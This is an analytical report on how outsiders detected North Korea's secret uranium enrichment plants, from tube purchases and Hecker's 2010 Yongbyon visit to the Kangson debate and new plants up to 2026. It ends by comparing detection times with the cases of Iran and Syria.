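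Uranium may also have travelled in the other direction. After Libya gave up its weapons programme, inspectors found uranium hexafluoride there, and the United States came to believe it was from North Korea. Heinonen dates the delivery to around 2000 and says it went through Pakistan. Tracing the origin of the Libyan cylinders took years, and the IAEA was still publishing new information about it in September 2011, according to Albright and Brannan's *ISIS Analysis of IAEA Safeguards Report* (2011).

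If the attribution is right, North Korea could make centrifuge feed a decade before it admitted to making any, but it is unclear where. North Korean engineers later said that Yongbyon's equipment for the preceding chemical step had corroded beyond use between 1994 and 2002. If their account is also right, the gas in Libya came from older stocks or from a conversion plant that nobody had located.

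### What aluminium tubes can and cannot show

North Korea's purchases of aluminium tubes alarmed American analysts more than any others. For *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant* (2007), Albright interviewed American, South Korean, Chinese and Japanese officials. He concluded that the main evidence for a large plant was North Korea's effort in the early 2000s to buy thousands of tubes from Germany and Russia, some of which it obtained. According to 38 North's *Happiness is a Warm CNC Machine Tool* (2013), the United States determined that the country had imported enough tubes for 4,000 centrifuges. The scale shocked the analysts, who suspected that a large plant was under construction but did not know where.

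One shipment became public through a court case. In April 2003, after a tip from German intelligence, French authorities had 214 tubes removed from a French freighter at the Egyptian port of Damietta (DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003)). The paperwork listed them as destined for the Chinese aircraft industry. German investigators believed that a North Korean state company had ordered the British-made tubes through a German firm (OODA Loop (2003)). Specialists estimated that centrifuges built with them could produce about 10 kilograms of enriched uranium in two years. That is less than half of what the IAEA counts as enough for a first weapon, so the shipment was more useful as a clue to North Korea's enrichment effort than as a supply of tubes.

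A centrifuge's rotor spins inside a stationary casing that holds the vacuum. The casing's diameter and length limit the size of the rotor, so a tube's dimensions can point to a particular design. The German tubes measured about 20 by 110 centimetres, and the Russian ones were reportedly the same size. Albright found them consistent with the outer casing of a P-2.

The metal supports this reading. A P-1 centrifuge has a rotor of high-strength aluminium, whereas a P-2 normally has a rotor of maraging steel, an exceptionally strong alloy, and only its casing is aluminium. The North Korean tubes were made from the 6000 series, a common family of aluminium alloys that is easy to buy and would be a sensible choice for a casing, which does not spin.

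Wall thickness matters too, and photographs rarely show it. In May 2009 North Korea's official newspaper printed a picture of metal tubes taken during Kim Jong Il's visit to a machine-tool factory at Huichon. The tubes were too long for their width to be casings of the kind the country had bought. They were closer to rotors, but 38 North judged that the pictures were not enough to determine their purpose. In the case of Iraq's aluminium tubes, the IAEA could measure the walls and show that they were too thick for a centrifuge.

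Even a perfect match shows only what a buyer could make. Albright argued that tubes alone are not reliable evidence of whether a plant exists, how far along it is or when it will be finished. North Korea might have bought whatever it could find and stored it, or started on a plant and given up. A European intelligence agency that knew about the purchase thought at the time that the tubes were for another country. Albright also noted that a state building thousands of P-2s would need bearings, maraging steel and other sensitive goods, and that nobody had seen North Korea buying these on a large scale.

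In February 2007 he concluded that a large plant "likely does not exist". That may well have been true at the time, but he was too dismissive of what the purchases could lead to. His later analysis, which Heinonen cites, found that North Korea's purchases around 2002 and 2003 could have been enough for 8,000 to 12,000 machines, though it still found no purchases of maraging steel.

### The confrontation of October 2002 and the loss of confidence

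Under the Agreed Framework, a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. It also committed to keeping an earlier pledge not to build enrichment plants. In October 2002 American officials went to Pyongyang and presented evidence that North Korea was breaking that pledge.

The North Koreans' reply is disputed. Kang Sok Ju, the first deputy foreign minister, reportedly acknowledged an enrichment programme, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Assessing North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Capabilities*. North Korea then denied having one. A former senior American official told Joel Wit, who had worked at the State Department, that the admission was less clear in the transcript than in later accounts of the meeting. According to Albright, nobody has reported that the North Koreans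 admitted to building a large plant. Most likely, Kang said something that the Americans could reasonably take as a confession but that added little to what they already believed.

The CIA's claims went further than the evidence described above. In a fact sheet for Congress on 19 November 2002, it cited "clear evidence indicating the North has begun constructing a centrifuge facility". It expected the plant to make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. Officials speaking to the press gave an earlier date, the end of 2003, and a higher estimate of output, enough uranium for six weapons a year.

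The Agreed Framework collapsed within months. The United States and its partners stopped the next oil shipment, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted the Yongbyon reactor after an eight-year shutdown (Nikitin, *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, 2013). It tested a plutonium bomb in 2006. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Challenge* (2010) blames Washington for giving up a working freeze because of an exaggerated threat. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis agrees that the threat was exaggerated, but he points out in Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010) that people disagreed only about the scale of the effort, since nobody questioned that North Korea was seeking to enrich uranium.

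Confidence in the CIA's estimate fell as years passed without anyone finding a plant. In 2004 an intelligence official told *USA Today* that the agency was "not certain there even is" an enrichment plant. By 2007 the CIA had lowered its assessment. The Congressional Research Service (2007) reported in December that US intelligence officials did not know where the programme was based and had become less sure of its scope. The February 2007 nuclear agreement between the United States, North Korea and four other countries covered plutonium but not enrichment.

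Khan later supported the higher estimates. In late 2009 the *Washington Post* reported his claim that North Korea had "maybe 3,000 or even more" centrifuges by 2002 (Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program*). Lewis thinks he was wrong. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Heinonen's timetable, because a country that received sample machines around 2000 would barely have reached small cascades by 2002.

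### Enriched uranium on a sample and on paper

In 2008, to answer questions about its programme, North Korea let the Americans sample metal from some of the aluminium tubes, which it had melted down, and gave them copies of production records from Yongbyon. American technicians found particles of highly enriched uranium on both the metal and the records.

The particles were the first physical evidence that enriched uranium had been near the programme, but they did not show who had enriched it. Iran's imported centrifuge parts had raised the same question five years earlier, and Khan's machines could also have carried particles from Pakistan to North Korea. The particles on the paper are harder to explain this way, because production records had no obvious reason to be near a centrifuge. But people can carry dust between buildings on their hands and clothes. The particles made secret enrichment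 in North Korea more likely, but did not indicate where it might be taking place.

North Korea then began to announce what it was doing. In April 2009, after the UN Security Council condemned a rocket launch, it said it would build a light-water reactor, a type that needs enriched fuel, and make the fuel itself. In June it announced it would begin enriching uranium, and in September it said its experiments had succeeded. Few specialists believed it had got far with enrichment.

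The Institute for Science and International Security reviewed the purchasing evidence in October 2010 and concluded that North Korea could build at least a pilot plant. It found no sign that the country had enough material for 3,000 centrifuges. UPI (2010) reported that when the institute asked where the centrifuges might be, a Western intelligence official spoke of "thousands of sites in North Korea". American inspectors had already visited one suspicious site, a tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri, and found it empty.

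### The visit of 12 November 2010

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the U.S. nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, had made six earlier trips to North Korea, and on each one officials had denied that the country was enriching uranium. In January 2010 he asked to see the enrichment technology they had since announced. *N. Korea Reveals Uranium-Enrichment Plant* (Crail, 2010) gives more credit for the eventual visit to Jack Pritchard, a former American envoy. When Pritchard visited Yongbyon in early November, staff told him that an enrichment plant existed, which surprised the Foreign Ministry officials he met afterwards. He urged those officials to show the plant to international inspectors, or at least to Hecker.

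About a week later Hecker arrived at Yongbyon with two Stanford colleagues, John W. Lewis and Robert Carlin. In *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, Hecker (2010) describes climbing polished granite steps to a second-floor control room. Through its windows he saw two long halls, one on each side, each with three lines of paired centrifuges running its length. He had expected a few small cascades. The control room had flat-screen monitors and would have fitted into a modern American plant, whereas the other control rooms he had seen at Yongbyon looked decades old.

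The chief process engineer told the visitors that he had not wanted to show them the plant but that his superiors had ordered it. When pressed repeatedly, he said the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, with a capacity of 8,000 separative work units (SWU) a year. He said it enriched uranium to an average of 3.5 percent and left waste containing 0.27 percent uranium-235. He denied that the centrifuges were P-1s and said that their rotors contained iron.

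These answers are consistent with one another:

8,000 SWU ÷ 2,000 centrifuges = 4 SWU per machine a year

Iran's P-1 centrifuges produced about 1 SWU each a year, so the figure fits a P-2, as does a rotor containing iron. Each kilogram of product takes about 4.6 SWU at the enrichment levels the engineer gave, so the plant could make roughly 1.7 tonnes a year. Hecker estimated up to 2 tonnes. The small reactor under construction nearby needed 4 tonnes for its first load. If operators rearranged the cascades, the plant could instead make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

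The visitors' hosts hurried them along, and they could not measure anything or check whether the machines were running. Looking down from the window, Hecker estimated by eye that each centrifuge was 20 centimetres wide and 1.8 metres tall. The width matches the tubes that North Korea had bought, but those were only 1.1 metres long. His estimate may have included fittings at the top and bottom, or the machines may have had different casings. The verification group VERTIC found that the centrifuges in photographs North Korea published many years later looked consistent with his description and with the German model on which the P-2 is based (Open Nuclear Network's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment*).

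It is less clear whether the plant was already enriching uranium. The North Koreans clearly meant to claim that it was running, since Hecker asked again and got an emphatic yes, and a senior official confirmed it. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) emphasizes the word "operational", which could mean that the plant was able to run but was not running. The better reason for doubt is that new cascades of this size usually take much longer to become fully operational. Albright and Walrond (2012), in *North Korea's Estimated Stocks of Plutonium and Weapon-Grade Uranium*, believed that the plant later produced low-enriched uranium, after problems in starting up.

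### Why the machines probably came from somewhere else

North Korea had once made metal fuel rods for its plutonium reactor in the hall. Hecker had walked through it in February 2008 to check that its equipment was disabled. An American technical team and IAEA inspectors worked at the complex until mid-April 2009, when North Korea expelled them. North Korean engineers said they had begun converting the building that month and had finished a few days before Hecker returned.

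That gave them about 19 months, which Lewis thought was enough to install 2,000 centrifuges at an ordinary pace of one small cascade a month. But before installation, somebody had to copy the P-2, make or buy thousands of parts, test single machines and learn to run them together, which takes years on Heinonen's timetable. Iran had needed about 20 years to get less far. Hecker (2011), in *What I saw in North Korea and why it matters*, concluded that North Korea had probably built and tested the system outside Yongbyon, because inspectors and American technicians were there for much of the period before April 2009.

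Hecker gave two different accounts of what happened next. At a briefing on 23 November 2010, according to Crail, he said that the centrifuges must have been installed in another plant first and then moved to Yongbyon. In an article a month later, Hecker (2010) wrote that North Korea had probably shown that the cascades worked at an undisclosed site and then duplicated them. The difference matters because the earlier site might be empty if workers moved the machines, but might still be running if they built copies.

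Albright and Walrond took a middle position, that Yongbyon could be the first production plant, with a smaller pilot plant elsewhere. North Korea said that it had never operated such a plant before and blamed its early difficulties on haste. One would expect start-up trouble from engineers who had run only a pilot plant. The claim of inexperience also suited the government, which denied having any other plant. In 2018 Albright publicly named a suspected site at Kangson, near Pyongyang, which may have been an earlier plant (Albright 2018, *Revisiting Kangsong*).

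### What US intelligence knew beforehand

After the visit, the *New York Times* reported that American officials knew the plant had not existed in April 2009. Americans had been at the complex until then, so officials would not have needed secret intelligence to know this, and the report does not show that anyone in Washington knew about the hall before North Korea revealed it. The intelligence official's remark about thousands of sites, made weeks earlier, suggests that at least his service did not know.

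Hecker states flatly that the plant was "undetected", but as a private visitor he could not have known everything in American files. An agency might also have noticed the building work without working out its purpose, or kept a suspicion to itself. But US officials had good reason to mention any earlier knowledge once the plant was public, as they did with Fordow, and the evidence from 2010 suggests that the plant surprised them. Pritchard, the first American known to have heard about the plant, was told by the people who ran it.

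### A new plant in a familiar building

Yongbyon was one of the most closely photographed places in North Korea, and satellites recorded the conversion as it happened. Commercial images from July and November 2009 show building work, and by September 2010 the hall had a new blue roof about 120 metres long. Lewis admitted that analysts had expected to find centrifuges in a tunnel under a mountain. The work at Yongbyon looked to them like the renovation of an old workshop.

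The building showed few other signs of enrichment. It measured 120 by 15 metres, or about 1,800 square metres, roughly an eighteenth of the area of one of the large halls at Natanz. The centrifuges would draw only 60 kilowatts, based on the National Academies' figure of 30 watts each. Much of the work took place under existing roofs, which hid the layout. The site already had buildings equipped to handle uranium and toxic gases, so North Korea had less to add than at an empty site.

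The enrichment plant was less conspicuous than even a reactor in the earliest stage of construction. Workers began digging the foundations for a new light-water reactor elsewhere in the same complex on 31 July 2010. Analysts noticed the construction in satellite images within about two months, although its purpose was unclear until North Korea explained it. By then, the conversion of the centrifuge hall had been under way for more than a year.

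Over the next decade, 38 North's analysts saw vapour from the cooling units, stains spreading on the roof and patches where snow had melted. Melted snow above the stations that feed uranium into the cascades was the most useful sign, because workers heat those stations only when the plant is running. But cooling units and warm roofs are common on industrial buildings, and they mean much more to an analyst who already knows that there are centrifuges inside. The analysts saw no uranium deliveries in the images, although at full capacity the plant, which North Korea later doubled in size, would have needed 20 to 30 large cylinders of uranium hexafluoride a year.

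### Why Hecker says he discovered nothing

In a talk at Los Alamos in January 2011, Hecker said the visit was "not a discovery of a secret facility". He had asked to see enrichment technology that North Korea had already announced, and the government had decided to show it to him. The UN's *Report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1874 (2009)* (2011) likewise describes North Korea as having revealed the programme.

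It is uncertain why North Korea showed visitors its centrifuges. Asked at the briefing in Washington, Hecker (2010), in *Return trip to North Korea*, said "We really don't know" and then offered some guesses. Satellite images would soon reveal that the new building was a reactor, and a reactor that needed enriched fuel gave North Korea a civilian reason for having centrifuges. Others would believe Hecker and his colleagues because they had reported accurately on earlier visits. He also suspected that North Korea wanted the world to know it had a second route to a bomb.

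The bright roof made Hecker think the hall was meant for reactor fuel, since a state hiding a weapons plant would be unlikely to choose one. The roof is weak evidence of future use, because the same machines can make either product, but it does suggest that North Korea never planned to keep the hall secret for long. The visit came about 19 months after construction began, at a time North Korea chose. Nobody can tell how long the hall would have gone unrecognised if North Korea had said nothing.

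## Kangson and the later North Korean plants, 2018 to 2026

Kangson is a walled compound on the edge of Chollima, a steel town just outside Pyongyang. North Korea built its main building between 2001 and early 2003, years before it converted the hall at Yongbyon that Siegfried Hecker saw in 2010. Kangson is the leading candidate for the earlier site that Hecker suspected. The public first heard of it in 2018, and for the next six years specialists disagreed about whether it enriched uranium.

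### From a defector's report to a building

A defector told the South Korean government about an enrichment plant at the site, according to Albright. The defector claimed to have worked nearby but did not claim to have worked inside. By about 2016 South Korea had passed the report to allied governments without judging whether it was true, and several of them began their own analysis.

A US intelligence source told The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, that the United States "took note of construction in 2007" at Kangson but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010. The 2007 date is odd because the outside of the main building had been finished for at least four years by then, though the source may have meant later work in the compound. The article gives no reason for the change in 2010. It may have been Hecker's visit that November, which gave analysts a new reason to look for an earlier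 plant, but that is a guess.

Albright discussed the site with officials from several governments for months, then presented it publicly in May 2018 despite their resistance. He called it Kangsong and did not know exactly where it was. He says he wanted the doubts among government analysts on the record before someone leaked the story without them. A few weeks later the *Washington Post* published a report that, by his account, left out those doubts, wrongly put the plant underground and dropped the "g" from its name.

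The new spelling helped outsiders find the building, because Kangson was the name for Chollima under Japanese rule and US intelligence often names North Korean military sites after nearby towns. Jeffrey Lewis and his team at the Middlebury Institute worked with The Diplomat to search the area for a large, secure building. They also reviewed North Korean footage of the leaders' visits to factories around Chollima and found only one large building that never appeared in it. A US government source then confirmed that this was the site US intelligence called Kangson, and The Diplomat published the location in July 2018.

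The researchers found the building themselves, but the name and the claim that it enriched uranium came from officials. The Diplomat stated flatly that the building was North Korea's first covert enrichment plant, but in the same article Lewis said his team "can't say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant". A month later the IAEA wrote that the building's size and history were "not inconsistent" with an enrichment plant, which Albright considered a weak endorsement. Governments also disagreed. One told Albright that the building did not look like a centrifuge plant. Another had earlier given him the names of four suspected plants, all from defectors, and Kangson was not among them.

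### Dating the construction

When Lewis's team began, Google Earth had images of the site from 2001 and 2009 but none from the years between. The team obtained one from 2002. Heinonen later added another in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant*, an article from December 2020. Together they give a fairly precise chronology:

- On 11 May 2001 the site was farmland.
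- On 20 April 2002 builders were laying the foundations of the main building, and four multi-storey residential blocks already stood beside it.
- On 28 January 2003 the main building had its walls and roof, but the security fence was unfinished.

In the 2003 image, snow had melted on parts of the roof. Lewis took this to mean that the plant might already be running. That seems too early. Workers were still building the interior, and heating it for them could have melted the snow. Heinonen's timetable also rules out even a demonstration plant before 2005. Albright suggests the plant was built by about 2005.

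Albright also compared Kangson's construction date with the dates of North Korea's purchases of centrifuge equipment. Purchases around 2008 were enough for about 2,000 machines, which matches the Yongbyon hall. The largest round of purchases, in 2002 and 2003, could have supplied several times as many, and Kangson was the only suspected plant of the right age. This is a good argument that Kangson belonged to the enrichment programme, but a weaker one that it held working centrifuges, since North Korea would have needed a factory for centrifuge parts at the same time.

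### Enrichment plant or machine workshop

Heinonen thought Kangson was probably a large workshop for making and testing centrifuge components. Centrifuges break and wear out, and he calculated that at a failure rate of 5 percent, the Yongbyon plant alone would need 200 replacements a year. He and Lewis's source both placed Kangson in the enrichment programme, but they disagreed about whether there was uranium in the building.

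Much of the evidence that drew attention to the site does little to settle this:

| Observation | If it is an enrichment plant | If it is a machine workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Main building about 110 by 50 metres | Room for roughly 6,000 P-2 centrifuges on one floor | Unremarkable; a nearby missile factory has larger buildings |
| Kilometre-long wall, housing inside it, monuments | Expected | Common at important North Korean factories |
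| No snow on the roof in eight images from 2017 and 2018 | Expected | Expected if the building is heated |
| Frequent trucks from 2009 to 2017 | Surprising | Expected |
| Tall building with two rows of windows | Unusual for this type of plant | Common |
| No air-conditioning units found | Hard to explain | Easy to explain |
| No sightings of uranium cylinders | Surprising, with 40 to 60 transfers a year at full capacity | Expected |

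The Diplomat and Albright drew opposite conclusions from the trucks. The Diplomat suggested that they could be carrying uranium in and out, and counted them as evidence for enrichment. Albright counted them as evidence against it, because a centrifuge plant that is running well needs few deliveries and the one at Yongbyon had no comparable traffic. His reading is better because he compared Kangson with a known plant. He also considered that Kangson might have failed and needed rebuilding, which would bring in truckloads of new machines, but then the work would have gone on for years, while North Korea fitted out Yongbyon in 18 months.

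Air conditioning is the most useful item in the table. Some centrifuge designs have water pipes around each machine to control its temperature, but the P-2 does not, so the air in the hall must stay at about 20 degrees Celsius through hot Korean summers. At Yongbyon the cooling units are easy to see. At Kangson, Albright found only what might be cooling towers, about 100 metres from the main building and apparently serving a different building. He could not rule out that he had missed the pipes.

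The lack of observed cylinder transfers is weaker evidence against enrichment at Kangson than it seems. Governments watching the site told a UN panel that they had seen no transfers of uranium hexafluoride cylinders, and Heinonen pointed out that these governments presumably had much better coverage than commercial satellites. But 38 North's analysts never saw uranium deliveries at Yongbyon either, even though they knew the building there held centrifuges.

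Heinonen's other main argument was that the building's structure did not suit centrifuges. Centrifuges usually stand on concrete pads that damp vibration and weigh several hundred kilograms each. If the building had two floors, he thought the pads would be too heavy for the upper one, and that engineers would not want centrifuges under a concrete floor that might collapse in an earthquake. If it had a single tall hall, as windows in the roof suggested, the hall was higher than the 6 metres that P-2s need. Albright reported that one Western government thought the building tall enough for two floors of P-2s, which would explain why some US analysts credited it with 12,000 machines. Centrifuge experts had told him that a country building its first plant would struggle with a two-floor design.

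Heinonen had the stronger case, based on what outsiders could see in 2020. The best evidence for enrichment was that American officials believed it was happening, and they had not explained their reasons.

### Kim Jong Un among the centrifuges

As late as 26 August 2024, the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) said only that Kangson "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the Yongbyon plant and that there were signs of activity. The agency had also watched North Korea start an annex along the south-western side of the main building in February 2024 and finish the exterior by early April.

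On 13 September North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un at a "uranium enrichment base", surrounded by centrifuges. *North Korea constructing new nuclear facility, IAEA reports* (Jeong, 2025) notes that they did not say where it was. In November, Rafael Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the cascades and equipment in the pictures were consistent with the structure of the main building at Kangson and its new annex. One photograph showed centrifuges being installed in the annex.

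The annex makes this identification more convincing. North Korea has many large rectangular halls, so a match with the main hall alone would be weak evidence. But the pictures also had to match an annex that had stood for only five months and was still being fitted out. Grossi now called Kangson an "undeclared enrichment facility", which the agency had not been willing to do in August. Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, treated its operation as established.

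State media published another set of photographs in January 2025, again without a location. They seem to show the old hall at Yongbyon. Lewis told Voice of America's Korean service that North Korea had by 2026 shown three plants: Kangson, the old Yongbyon hall and a new building at Yongbyon. Kangson and the new building match the photographs from September 2024 and June 2026, which leaves the old hall for the January pictures.

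Heinonen was wrong about how the building was being used by 2024, but he may have been right about its earlier use. Albright suggested in 2018 that North Korea might have built Kangson for another purpose and converted it later, as it did with the hall at Yongbyon. The photographs cannot rule this out, because they show the interior only in 2024. The American suspicion of 2010 makes a very late conversion less likely, but it rests on one anonymous source.

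This makes it hard to say how long the discovery took. If Kangson was an enrichment project from the start, the United States first suspected a nuclear role at least nine years after construction began. US intelligence was confident by mid-2018, but the exact date it became so is not public. The IAEA did not become confident until 2024, when North Korea itself published the pictures.

### A second plant at Yongbyon

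In mid-December 2024 builders broke ground on a new building at Yongbyon, about 1,800 metres north of the old centrifuge hall. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research body, dated the start of work from satellite images, as reported in KBS World's *Fotos satelitales muestran nueva instalación para enriquecer uranio en Yongbyon*. Builders drilled dozens of holes, and some observers at first thought they were preparing a burial site for radioactive waste, according to KBS World's *Phỏng đoán Bắc Triều Tiên xây dựng cơ sở làm giàu uranium*. The holes are now thought to have been for foundations.

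The finished building measures about 120 by 45 metres, close to the size of the one at Kangson. Grossi publicly compared the two on 9 June 2025, about six months after work began (Anadolu Agency's *UN nuclear watchdog ‘monitoring’ new construction in North Korea* (2025)). In its annual report that August, the IAEA said the exterior was completed in May, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea may be expanding uranium enrichment, international atomic watchdog warns*. The agency could recognise this building quickly because it was already watching Yongbyon closely and, since the photographs of September 2024, had known what another North Korean enrichment plant looked like inside and out.

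The agency grew more confident as the equipment went in. In March 2026 it reported that the power supply and cooling capacity resembled Kangson's and that workers were probably fitting out the interior. In April the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that North Korea was building a "probable additional uranium enrichment facility" at Yongbyon. *Kim Jong Un inspects new nuclear plant, plans ‘exponential’ weapons production ramp-up* (Lendon, Bae and Ripley, 2026) reports both statements. Grossi said in Seoul in April that the external features pointed to a significant expansion of enrichment capacity (Newsmax's *UN Watchdog*, 2026).

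The March comparison is also relevant to the older dispute. The agency compared the new building's cooling with Kangson's, so it had presumably identified cooling equipment at Kangson that neither Albright nor Heinonen had found. That equipment may have been there all along, or North Korea may have added it with the annex in 2024.

### Matching the photographs of June 2026

Kim toured a new plant on 3 June 2026, and state media published pictures the next day without naming the place. The IAEA said within days that the interior was consistent with the new building at Yongbyon. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* also identifies Yongbyon as the likely location.

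Shin Jae-woo of the Open Nuclear Network, a research group, explained to Voice of America how the pictures were matched to the building. They show two different halls whose dimensions fit the building, numbered cascades, and a row of central supporting pillars. The pillars are particularly good evidence because satellites photographed them during construction and the roof has hidden them since the middle of 2025. Analysts had used similar reasoning at Al Kibar.

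Grant Christopher of VERTIC concluded that the building has two floors, each laid out much like the main hall at Kangson but with a seventh column of centrifuges. The hall with a white ceiling is probably upstairs and the one with a black ceiling downstairs. North Korea was therefore willing to put centrifuges on an upper floor. This weakens Heinonen's structural argument about Kangson, although engineers may have attempted a design in 2025 that they would have avoided in 2002.

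The specialists differ slightly in how sure they are that the pictures show the new building. Lewis was "fairly confident". Shin thought it likely but warned that the pictures may not all come from the same place. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, said "we're not sure". An IAEA report dated 28 August 2026 identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, with cascades on both floors and room for up to 28 (The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*). That makes it the largest of the known plants, according to Financial News (2026).

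Estimates of its capacity differ by a factor of two. Lewis also counted 28 cascades and put the total at about 4,600 centrifuges. VERTIC estimated that the plant could hold more than 9,000 and produce about 160 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, over six times what the IAEA counts as enough for a first weapon. If both totals refer to 28 cascades, they imply very different cascades:

4,600 ÷ 28 ≈ 164 centrifuges each

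9,000 ÷ 28 ≈ 321 centrifuges each

The original Yongbyon hall had 2,064 centrifuges in six cascades, or 344 each, which is closer to VERTIC's figure. But the estimates may also differ because Lewis counted only what was visible. The photographs show less of the lower hall, which Christopher expects North Korea to fill like the upper one. Albright thinks production estimates may need to come down in any case, because the pictures show broken centrifuges and fewer systems to protect the cascades than he expected.

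### The latest findings

The August report also found signs that the Kangson annex had been enriching uranium since January 2026, about 21 months after its exterior was finished. In September, *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon* (Zwirko, 2026) used commercial images to show that builders had begun another annex, to the original Yongbyon hall. Grossi confirmed the construction on 18 November and said the exterior had been complete since late October (Arab News, *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon*, 2026). In early December, *North Korea starts large new construction project at Yongbyon nuclear complex* (Zwirko, 2026) reported that work had begun on a large new facility beside the main reactor. Zwirko thought it was probably connected with Kim's call for more nuclear material, but its exact purpose is not yet known.

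North Korea has shut out inspectors since 2009, so no outsider has taken a sample or measured a machine at any of these plants. The IAEA has said that without access it cannot confirm whether a facility is operating, how it is configured or what it is for. Photographs provide only some of this information. Christopher did not rule out that North Korea had staged some of what it showed, but he pointed out that a convincing fake would take nearly as much work and skill as a real plant.

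A photograph also cannot show how far the uranium is enriched. Lewis noticed that state media called only Kangson a plant for weapons-grade uranium, and described the two plants at Yongbyon more loosely as producing weapons-grade nuclear material. He suggested that some of the capacity at Yongbyon might be making low-enriched fuel for the light-water reactor, which could produce plutonium.

The number of plants is also uncertain. In 2018 The Diplomat reported that US military intelligence had detected a third covert site. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) names Kusong as a suspected location alongside Yongbyon and Kangson. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said in 2025 that four enrichment facilities were running every day (The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility, UN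 nuclear watchdog* (2026)). In September 2025 Grossi named only Kangson and Yongbyon as active enrichment sites, and the new Yongbyon building was not yet in use. Unless Chung was counting annexes separately, he was including plants that the IAEA has not publicly identified.

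## How long each discovery took, with the misses and false alarms

North Korea may have enrichment plants that nobody outside the country has identified, so a list of discovered sites may not include every secret site. The table compares how long outsiders took to find a building, work out what it was for and tell anyone in the five best-documented cases. It uses the best-supported dates and gives ranges where sources disagree.

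| | Natanz | Al Kibar | Fordow | Yongbyon hall | Kangson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction began | 2000 or 2001 | April to August 2001 | 2006 or 2007 (2002 for the original project) | April 2009 | 2001 or early 2002 |
| First suspicion of such a facility | 1990s | 2001 to 2003 | Soon after Natanz became public | By 2002 | By 2002 |
| Location found | Late 2001 to mid-2002 | 2005 or 2006 | 2004 or earlier | November 2010 | 2007, by one anonymous account |
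| Purpose identified with confidence | Late 2001 to mid-2002 | March 2007 | Early 2009 (2008 by one account) | November 2010 | 2010 to mid-2018 (IAEA: 2024) |
| Inspectors or public learned of it | June 2002 (IAEA), August 2002 (public) | Autumn 2007 (leaks), April 2008 (officially) | September 2009 | November 2010 | May to July 2018 |
| Detection lag | 1 to 2 years | 5½ to 6 years | 1½ to 3 years (about 7 from 2002) | 19 months | About 9 to 17 years |
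| Disclosure lag | Up to 6 months | 6 months to the leaks, 13 to the briefing | About 6 months, longer if 2008 is right | Days | Unknown, at most 8 years |
| First lead | Purchases and foreign suppliers | Contacts with North Korea | Inference from Natanz | Purchases | Purchases |
| What gave the location | Satellite images | Satellite images | Satellite images | The state itself | Satellite images, later a defector |
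| What settled the purpose | Satellite images and purchases | Stolen photographs | Human source and intercepts | Guided visit | Not public (US); state photographs (IAEA) |

The figures for Kangson are based on the assumption that North Korea intended the building for enrichment from the start. If it converted the building later, the detection lag is shorter.

### Finding a building and knowing what it is

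Satellite images located four of the five buildings, but they helped to establish the purpose of only one, Natanz, without evidence from inside. Analysts already knew of purchases that pointed to a centrifuge programme, and they could see two enormous pits at the site before the roofs went on. Elsewhere the decisive evidence came from a Syrian official's computer, sources inside Iran, or North Korea's own displays.

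Understanding a building after finding it took up to two years at Al Kibar, about five at Fordow, and between three and eleven at Kangson. More frequent satellite images would have shortened some of these waits, especially at Al Kibar, where the Americans missed the early construction. They would have helped less at Fordow, where analysts were already looking at the right mountain.

Syria's reactor took longer to identify than Natanz, even though a working reactor is much easier to detect than a centrifuge plant. Syria never started the reactor, so it produced no heat to detect. Estimates of how visible a facility is in operation are therefore a poor guide to how soon anyone will notice it under construction.

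For anyone trying to stop a weapons programme, discovering a plant before it produces anything matters more than how many years the discovery takes. Natanz, Al Kibar and Fordow were all discovered before they had produced anything. North Korea revealed the Yongbyon hall only days after saying it was finished. Kangson may have enriched uranium for more than a decade before the public heard of it, though nobody has established when it started.

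Five cases is a small sample, and some of the discoveries influenced others. The discovery of Natanz led Western services to look for a second Iranian plant, and the Yongbyon hall led analysts to look for an earlier North Korean one. The United States was also watching all three countries closely. A secret plant in a country that nobody suspected might take much longer to find.

### The sites that are missing

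The average lag in the record is too short because a site enters the record only when somebody discovers it. Suppose states start ten secret plants in 2000, and five take 2 years to find while the other five take 30. In 2026 an observer would know about only the first five and would calculate an average lag of 2 years, although the true average would be 16.

Kangson illustrates this bias. A similar table made at the end of 2010 would have listed four sites, with a longest lag of about six years. Kangson, the fifth site, was already standing then, and its lag turned out to be the longest. Today's table likewise omits any site that is still hidden, because its lag is not yet known.

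The nuclear archive that Israel seized in Tehran in 2018 revealed facilities, equipment and activities that the IAEA had not known about, according to FDD (2019), a report from a Washington research group that takes a hard line on Iran. Most of that work dated from before 2004, so inspectors had investigated Iran for about 15 years without learning of it.

Analysts can also infer from a site they have found that something else remains hidden. Days after the Fordow announcement, Gerami and Acton suggested in *What Else Is Iran Hiding?* (2009) that Iran might also have a secret conversion plant to feed Fordow, or might have bought the feed illicitly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* argued that Fordow's capacity was so small that the plant made sense only if Iran planned to add better machines or more plants. Iran did announce ten more enrichment sites on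 29 November 2009, though many Western commentators dismissed this as bravado.

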